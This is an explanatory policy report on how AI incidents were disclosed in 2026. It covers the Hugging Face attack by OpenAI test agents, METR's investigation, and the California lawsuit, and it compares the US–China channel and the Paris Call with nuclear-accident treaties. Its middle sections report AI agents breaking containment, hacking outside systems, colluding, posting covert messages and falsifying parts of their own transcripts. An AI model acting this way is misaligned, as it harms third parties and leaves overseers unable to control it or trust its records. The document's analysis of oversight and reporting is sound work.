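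| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | No date given | No date given | No date given | 30 July | At least 91 days to the public for the earliest |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | By 17 October | By 17 October (the victim is a government) | By 17 October | About four months to discovery for the earliest |
| Real systems hacked in tests (Meta) | No date given | No date given | No date given | No date given | By 26 August | Cannot be calculated |

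The table has gaps because reporting is voluntary. A company that writes its own notice can say what happened but leave out when it found out, the date outsiders most need to judge whether it reported promptly. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face is the exception, and people can criticize the company's handling of the June alert only because the report includes dates.

### What METR and Redwood could investigate

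OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They questioned how the company had selected the records it gave them, and OpenAI invited them back twice, on 5–6 and 15–16 August.

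METR says both return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly, so a report based on only two days of access would have been poorer. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main unauthorized message board. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. To check that the records were reasonably complete, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them.

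The investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents, all supposed to be isolated, had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR saw only small-scale tests of this, but could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Future investigators of AI incidents will have to check whether the AI systems involved altered the records.

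METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to work through the records. Its money comes from elsewhere, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Free use of the models is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee because METR could not keep it as income, but the investigation could hardly have dealt with so much text without it. OpenAI also had to raise the usage limits tenfold over the three visits.

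The publication terms favoured OpenAI. METR could describe the general scope and conditions of its work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

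METR also wrote that it knew its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. METR had access only by invitation, without the treaty backing that IAEA inspectors had when they faced the same pressure in Iran.

The most important limits were on what the investigators could examine. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later spread through OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much the agents had compromised, or whether the company's investigation and repairs were adequate. They also did not cover the decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, although the alert itself fell within the period. METR could therefore explain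 what the agents did in July much better than why nobody at OpenAI stopped them. METR also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so the timeline of who knew what at OpenAI still depends on the company's own account.

### METR's proposals for later incidents

METR had published proposals for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should first establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were on, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should ask whether the agents tried to deceive people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. To understand the causes, investigators should also ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's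 planned fixes would deal with it.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests doing narrower ones first to get basic facts out sooner. That makes sense for AI, because other developers may be running similar tests in the meantime.

Six of the seven questions in the Hugging Face case closely matched METR's list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the incident. This was reasonable because some of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible, though the answer could also shift some blame from the models to the test. OpenAI decided how much of METR's list to accept, and the questions on training, planned fixes, worse behaviour and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern were dropped.

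METR also has an inquiry at Anthropic, presumably on the same financial terms, since METR takes no payment for any of its risk assessments. In November, METR's list of updates included two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but no findings from the inquiry. The list also omits the Hugging Face report, so findings may have been published without being listed. The first things to check in any findings are who chose the dates and whether METR could examine the company's own response, since those were the weak points at OpenAI.

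### Where a company could report

Developers already had a channel for sharing information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI.

Such an agreement could have been useful in 2026, when, according to ITPro, incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic involved "misconfigurations" by the same outside testing firm, Irregular. A company that spotted the fault early could have warned the others to check their own tests. But warning competitors does not help the owner of the system the agents entered, and the agreement, which is between the Forum's members, gives outsiders no right to be informed. OpenAI's account of its first response to the Hugging Face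 attack does not mention the Forum.

In October the US government began work on its own channel. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will review how federal agencies learn of AI breaches and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including under the agencies' existing powers. On 17 October Clayton said a central priority was a timely and comprehensive process for reporting incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* adds that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, and that Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason.

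After Anthropic's incidents became public, the Force also issued a statement calling notification and repair "not optional" but a critical national security duty. It said it would not tolerate late reports, and Clayton demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic. The statement named no penalty, and UA.News notes that the report of it gave no way to check compliance. If mandatory reporting was still only under consideration, a court probably could not yet enforce the duty, apart from any deadlines in state law. A company with government contracts would still hesitate to ignore a demand from the director of national intelligence. The missing details are also a problem for companies that want to comply, because they need to know which events to report, to whom and how soon.

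### What companies volunteered and what others brought out

Hugging Face was the first to report publicly that it had been attacked. OpenAI then volunteered that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had not been able to establish this, although it might have done so eventually, since its evidence included the name of an OpenAI system. OpenAI's first account gave little detail. On 29 July, it updated its original announcement (OpenAI, 2026) to name its outside advisers and investigators. The headline of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, sums up the difference between the two companies at that point.

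The August technical report was much better. It disclosed the ignored alert, the earlier takeover of an internal system, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after the attack. According to NPR, the company also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. No outsider could have supplied most of this information, so voluntary disclosure was useful. The same is true of Anthropic's and Meta's announcements, though both came after Hugging Face had made the subject impossible to avoid.

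Journalists reported some details that the companies had left out. Anthropic's report on its later incidents did not name the systems involved, but press reports then identified the State Department and the Philadelphia police. Time quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". A letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases repeated that remark and asked for a list of every case in which agents had escaped containment. It also asked whether OpenAI had withheld information from METR and Redwood, and how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages its agents had posted on public websites.

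Other officials also sought information from OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP. In August a coalition of 15 states had demanded more transparency. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI describes the main model as an internal prototype it never meant to release. State prosecutors were evidently still unsure whether a model had been released.

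California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued the company on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If the allegation is accurate, the state investigation privately obtained a figure that the public had not learned from months of voluntary reports.

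IBTimes UK notes that the company reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the Hugging Face break-in, so the count alone does not show how many cases had a victim who should have received notice.

California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, stonewalled the investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up. It argues that the company's testing amounts to unfair competition and a public nuisance. Bonta's office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

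OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

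California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The state may count violations differently, for instance by counting each misleading statement, but a court order on testing and monitoring would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines.

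## The US–China incident channel and the Paris Call

California could subpoena OpenAI because the company is based there. A foreign government has no such power over an American developer whose agents get into that government's systems. It has to rely on the developer or the US government to tell it. Two non-binding agreements from the autumn of 2026 might help. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November nine governments and a group of companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which covers incident warnings and outside evaluation.

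### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi had already agreed in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety. The Biden administration had held only one such meeting with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Former American officials argued for trying again because the talks would teach Washington something about China's advances and weaknesses, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. China could have the same motive, which would give both sides a reason to seek more information than they share.

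On 20 September, before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He described the aim as more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026).

The White House published the result late on 25 September, and Chinese ministries and state media gave their versions over the next three days. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both main texts. Details of who leads the talks come from China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

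| Point | American text | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026"; before the end of November, according to the commerce ministry |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
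| Who leads | Nobody named in the passage on AI | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, within the existing trade talks |

The two governments use different terms mostly because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and under that definition the channel would cover none of the incidents of 2026. The two governments probably mean the same thing, but they will need a shared definition to decide which events to report.

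The last row of the table matters more. Bessent and He are their countries' chief trade negotiators, and China places the AI dialogue inside the trade talks. The dialogue started quickly because the two men were already meeting. According to the commerce ministry, they held the first session during their September talks, although Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first. The drawback is that the AI channel could end if the trade talks collapse. The two countries' trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, and they are in a bitter dispute over American limits on chip exports.

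### From September to Shenzhen

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, which suggests the channel was not yet working. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) also reports his warning that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

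Chinese evaluators are unlikely to get access to new American models soon, since the White House wanted even British testers to wait for them. Sharing test methods is a much smaller step than sharing models, and it could still be useful. If both countries' testers look for the same warning signs, both governments will understand a message about one of those signs in the same way.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The Chinese account also mentioned keeping AI under human control, according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział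 ws. Tajwanu* (2026), a Polish report published before the White House had released any account.

American officials then described more than the written record contains. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The day after the summit, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

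Whether the dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised, depends on what counts as a meeting. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had taken the promised "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen summit itself. On that reading, the governments kept their promise, though the summit also had to cover trade, Taiwan and drug smuggling. By the end of November, neither government appears to have announced a separate session on AI or the opening of the channel they had agreed to create.

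### What the two governments have not defined

Nobody has published a definition of an incident for the channel. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what notice each side would give the other. Bessent has mentioned autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are examples of threats, but an official on duty would need a threshold for deciding when to use the channel.

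The July attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the threshold is to set. One American company's agents attacked another American company, so a rule about harm to the other country would probably not have required a call to Beijing. Yet Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face, and the developers that test their own agents for hacking ability could, if warned, have checked for the same fault. A rule based on damage would not help much either, because the damage is usually unclear in the first days, when a warning is most useful.

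Who would make the call is also unsettled. Bessent and He can lead a dialogue, but neither runs an agency that would detect an escaped AI agent. The American caller could be the Treasury, the Super Intelligence Force or an intelligence agency. Several Chinese bodies could claim the role on their side. Each side needs one office that is always open and authorized to answer without first asking a minister.

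Neither text sets a deadline. A deadline that runs from discovery would at least stop officials from spending more days on the wording, though it would not have made the warning about Hugging Face any earlier.

The hardest gap to fill is what happens after one government warns the other. Suppose American officials tell Beijing that a test agent has accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network. To Chinese officials, the intrusion would look like espionage, and the warning could be a cover story. They would want logs, a way to identify the agent's traffic, and proof that the developer had shut it down. The Americans would worry about revealing how the model works, and about China publishing the admission or using it to justify sanctions. A 1986 convention addressed some of these matters for nuclear accidents, but the September 2026 texts give the channel one sentence each.

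### Whether either government would know

The channel also has a domestic problem in both countries. Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, argue that neither government currently receives the information it would have to pass on. They make this argument in an October essay for Project Syndicate, whose Spanish version is titled *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

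No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have reporting laws, but federal bills such as the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act have stalled. The White House Accord does not create such a requirement, and the Super Intelligence Force can only recommend rules that others would have to enforce.

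China has the opposite problem. Its government has broad authority over technology companies, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, recently required safety testing, traceable models and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share oversight, and some lack technical staff, so officials who can demand any information from a company may not know what to request. Many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records.

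Lee and Hedlin therefore want domestic reforms first. They say Washington should publish its testing framework and make it binding, and an industry body or government agency should choose and pay the companies' auditors. Beijing should have its internet regulator set reporting rules and leave the tests to technical bodies. They also recommend, as a possible template, a scheme by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia that sorts models into green (safe to release in full), yellow (release in stages or with restricted access) and red (release suspended until a review).

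The argument is largely right, and the American incidents of 2026 support it. Even the State Department did not recognize the visa applications it had received from an Anthropic test model. Still, a government can use the line to ask questions without having reports from its own companies. If Chinese officials saw an unfamiliar agent moving through a hospital's computers, they could ask Washington whether an American developer was running a test. Washington could then ask the few companies that might be responsible, which is much easier than watching them all constantly. The channel could be somewhat useful before the reforms Lee and Hedlin propose, mainly for incidents that the victim notices.

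### What earlier hotlines needed in order to work

Commentators compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teletype link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up by a memorandum in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken about 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded and translated.

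The operators sent each other test messages every hour, often passages of literature, so that each side knew the machines worked and that someone was reading. The leaders first used the link in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, exchanging about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Radar could show the Soviets aircraft but not their purpose. An AI channel would often be used in the same way, to explain activity the other side had already detected.

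The hotline memorandum did not list the events that required a message. A separate agreement in 1971 defined some of them by requiring immediate notice of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The two governments could add this definition later because they already had a working line. The United States and China could likewise open a channel first and later define which incidents require a message.

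The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 is probably a more useful precedent for routine work. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely and sometimes colliding, and each side's aircraft had been flying low over the other's ships. The two navies agreed to follow rules on distance and signalling and to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. They also agreed to exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés and to meet every year to review how the rules were working.

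At the reviews, officers went through the year's cases with photographs and charts, mostly in private. An officer who harassed a ship could expect the other navy to tell his superiors. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement cannot explain all of the decline, since relations also changed in those years, but both navies thought it worth keeping.

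The 1972 agreement and the 2026 channel both took effect on signature, without a vote in the US Senate. The 1972 agreement was still binding in international law, and either side had to give six months' notice before ending it. The 2026 channel has no notice period, so a government could stop answering without warning.

China has refused American calls after military incidents before. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan. American diplomats and commanders tried for hours to reach Chinese counterparts, who would not take their calls. In 2008 the two countries agreed on a direct line between their defence ministries. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his counterpart. China declined, saying the American action had not created the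 right atmosphere for one.

Chinese leaders seem to have granted or withheld conversations according to the state of relations, and equipment was not the obstacle in either case. Beijing also suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China's own argument for reticence in these military cases was that safety rules make it less risky for the Americans to keep spying near the Chinese coast.

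Regular use would make silence more noticeable and more awkward, though it would not remove that political habit. If the two AI offices exchanged a test message every day and reviewed past cases twice a year, an unanswered call would break a routine, and officials would have practised on small matters before a large one came up. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for this kind of regular contact. At the September summit the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November. The AI channel has no published meeting schedule beyond November.

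### The Paris Call

The Paris Call has more participants than the US–China channel and a much longer text. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video, and the signatories adopted the declaration that day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full wording and lists nine governments and nine companies:

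- Governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The lists differ slightly between sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI of Japan. It lists only six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The Dutch list is official and probably more reliable for the governments.

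The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and neither list includes xAI. Of the six companies that had signed the White House Accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI joined the Call. Most of the company signatories do not train frontier models, so the declaration covers two of the most important developers but not several others.

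#### Independent evaluation

Under the Call, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives evaluators less than a week can therefore say that this is its existing practice. The Call sets no minimum time or depth of access and gives evaluators no right to publish. It is still a little firmer than the Seoul commitments of 2024.

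Another, more firmly worded passage commits the signatories to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. This could be valuable in a country that has such standards, but it adds very little where the national authority relies on voluntary testing, as in the United States.

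The most concrete promise is that developers will build mechanisms that can stop a model within their control, including during training and internal use. This is well aimed, because the worst incidents of 2026 happened in tests before release. But staff must also decide to use these mechanisms, and OpenAI's staff did not do so after the June alert.

#### The public repository

The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could include test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. Global News suggests that this would be clearer than the cryptic warnings AI companies often issue about their own models.

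Evaluators use different methods, so readers usually cannot compare one team's results with another's. If the repository works, its standard format would make these differences visible. The Call does not specify who will run the repository, when it will open or who decides that a finding is sensitive. A developer could submit reassuring results and withhold the rest on security grounds. One simple safeguard would be to record that a test took place even when its results stay secret.

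#### Early warning

The section on incidents opens with a commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and describes rapid alerts as essential, but its operative sentence is weaker. The signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They have therefore agreed only to consider an alert system, and the agreement leaves out the people who would answer the alerts.

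The Call is still better than the US–China texts in two respects. It provides for information to pass between companies and governments, between governments, and between companies. It also covers "precursor signals of serious harm", which would include many near misses. A near miss gives warning without causing damage, and a developer has less to fear from admitting one than from admitting an incident that caused harm.

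The governments separately commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, where employees can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, this could become one of the most useful parts of the Call. A French or British channel could not easily protect an employee in California from losing their job, but it could give them somewhere to send a warning.

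### The network of institutes

The Call mentions the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science as a source of help with common methods. Government institutes and equivalent bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network, which does not include China, took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator.

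The network cannot require developers to provide their models. So far it has mainly produced a series of joint tests, in which institutes run the same evaluation and compare results. American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first in late 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, and found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the result.

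A larger exercise in early 2025 tested whether safeguards work equally well across languages. It covered two open-weight models and ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI systems used to grade the answers also varied, so the testers had people check them too. An institute that tested only in English could therefore pass a model whose safeguards are weaker in other languages.

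The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on ranking the models. For instance, an agent may fail a task because it refuses, lacks the ability or is in a test environment that breaks, and a simple score does not show which of these happened.

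These results are modest, but the repository's entries could not be compared without this kind of work. The network is less suited to early warning. Its members are testers who plan exercises over months, and only four of the ten founding members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are on the Dutch list of signatories.

### Whether the Call needs teeth

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Without such limits, two developers could both carry out the risk management that the Call describes, find the same danger in their models, and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking a commitment.

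Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the statement would never work without regulators and people to follow it up, because voluntary standards had not worked before. He had nothing against its contents. The Call has no secretariat, reporting date or penalty, whereas even the Seoul commitments had a deadline for companies to publish their safety methods.

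The sponsors present the declaration as a beginning. Macron said that AI was advancing rapidly and posed "real risks to our collective security", and that the meeting had won commitments to better independent evaluation, better sharing of alerts and more responsibility for developers. The declaration, also published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is based on the claim that no state, company or international organization can manage these risks alone. Its stated aim is to lay foundations. On this view, agreeing on formats and definitions now will let companies and governments write rules faster later.

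This has some merit, because a reporting law is easier to draft when the people it covers already use the same categories. The usual defence of soft wording, that it brings in parties that would refuse strict terms, is weaker here because the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out of the Call anyway. The soft wording may still have helped to keep OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in.

The nine governments that signed could answer some of the criticism without anyone's permission. They could start the repository with results from their own testers, since Britain's AISI already publishes results on named models. They could also set a date for the first review and record which developers had declined to contribute.

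## Nuclear accidents: voluntary guidelines before Chernobyl, a convention after it

The US–China channel and the Paris Call both lack rules on which incidents require a warning and what the warning should contain. Governments wrote such rules for nuclear accidents in the 1980s, first in non-binding guidelines that the IAEA published in January 1985, and then in a treaty after the explosion at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union did not admit the explosion until Sweden had detected the fallout.

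### What the guidelines asked for

Experts from nineteen states, including the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, helped write the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), also known as INFCIRC/321. The guidelines were for neighbouring countries that wanted to prepare together for a nuclear emergency. Each pair or group of neighbours would use them as a model for its own arrangement, and until it concluded one, its governments had not agreed to warn each other.

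The experts recommended that neighbouring countries treat an event as reportable if radioactive material had crossed a border, or might cross one, and could be of "radiological safety significance". They also offered a more practical test based on nuclear plants' existing emergency plans. These plans graded accidents by severity, and planners drew zones around each plant where people might need protection. If the plan required an alert to authorities outside the site, and the zone reached into a neighbouring country, that country should be told "forthwith".

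The rest of the text covers details that the AI agreements of 2026 leave out. Each country would name a contact who could answer at any hour, test the line frequently, and agree on a language and a way to verify messages. After an accident it would report what happened and when, the characteristics of the release, the weather, the radiation measurements and any steps to protect the public. Neighbours would also hold joint exercises and consider sending liaison staff to each other during an emergency. They would keep exchanged information confidential.

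The practical test suited plants close to a border. Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign country, while emergency zones usually extend a few tens of kilometres. The broader definition covered the accident only if Soviet officials recognized how far the fallout might travel.

### From the explosion to the first Soviet statement

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The authorities began to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant, at about 2 p.m. the next day, but they told no foreign government.

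On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. After they ruled that out, Swedish experts concluded from the winds and the radioactive particles that the source was in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked about an accident but got no confirmation. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences saying that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl.

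Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet commission on the accident, later blamed the delay on a failure to understand the accident's scale and to realize that contamination would cross the border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Officials may not have realized in the first hours that contamination would cross the border, but it is hard to accept that they still didn't understand the accident's scale after they had decided to evacuate a town of nearly 50,000 people.

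The guidelines seem to have made no difference in those three days. By staying silent, the Soviet Union ignored advice that its own experts had helped to write. It apparently had no arrangement with Sweden based on the guidelines, so it broke no promise to Sweden. When asked in September what a treaty would have changed, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

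### A treaty in six months

On 21 May, the IAEA's Board of Governors called for a treaty. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and, working from drafts by the agency's staff, agreed on the treaty and on a second convention covering emergency assistance. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) includes the record of their last session, in which many of them explained what they disliked about the result.

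The main dispute was over nuclear weapons. Many states wanted the treaty to cover every accident, whatever its source. The American expert argued that weapons posed too little risk to the public to be included, and until the day before the session ended he had instructions to oppose even an implicit mention of them. The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside the treaty's scope. All five nuclear-weapon states promised to report weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour.

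India was disappointed but signed because of those promises. In a statement reproduced in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1993), it said it considered public declarations of state policy as valid as other international commitments. The treaty therefore still relied on pledges to cover the accidents that the most powerful states were least willing to discuss.

On 22 September 1986, the IAEA told governments in *Action by States Following the Adoption of Conventions at the Special Session* that they could sign the conventions immediately after adoption. On 26 September, the General Conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident by consensus, and 50 countries signed it at once.

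The convention needed only three states to accept it as binding before it could enter into force, and they could do so by signature alone. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did, and it entered into force 30 days later, on 27 October, six months after the explosion. Argentina had objected to the low number and to the rule that a state was bound if it signed without mentioning ratification. Of the three countries, only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power plants, so the convention at first bound hardly any of the governments most likely to have an accident.

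### What the convention took from the guidelines

The United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) is close to the guidelines on what to report but quite different on who must report it.

| Point | Guidelines of 1985 | Convention of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives notice | Neighbours that have made an arrangement | Every party, for accidents at its own facilities or those under its control |
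| Who receives it | The neighbour's authorities | All states that are or may be affected, and the IAEA, which informs others |
| Trigger | A release that has crossed or might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | Almost the same |
| Practical test | Whether the plant's emergency zone reaches the neighbour | None |
| Data | Facility, time and nature of the accident, its likely development, the release, weather, measurements, protective steps | The same, plus the exact location, the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
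| Secrecy | All information confidential | Information free to use unless the sender gives it in confidence |
| Joint planning | Exercises, liaison staff, comparable measurements | Left to optional agreements between states |

The drafters took the central phrase of the trigger and most of the list of data from the guidelines. They added the legal duty, the agency's role as a relay and a clause on disputes, but left out most of the practical planning. Many states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, exempted themselves from the disputes clause. Argentina complained in August about the missing planning and wanted technical committees to put the guidelines' chapters on reportable events and joint planning into practice.

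The most damaging omission was a practical test for when a government must report an accident. Article 1 requires a report if the accident has caused or may cause a release across a border that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The Dutch expert pointed out that the country where the accident happened would judge both the significance of the release and the likelihood that it would affect anyone else. Experts from Switzerland, Portugal and Canada also wanted a clearer definition. Shcherbina's excuse would have worked almost as well under the convention, because a government that does not expect fallout to cross its border can claim it has nothing to report.

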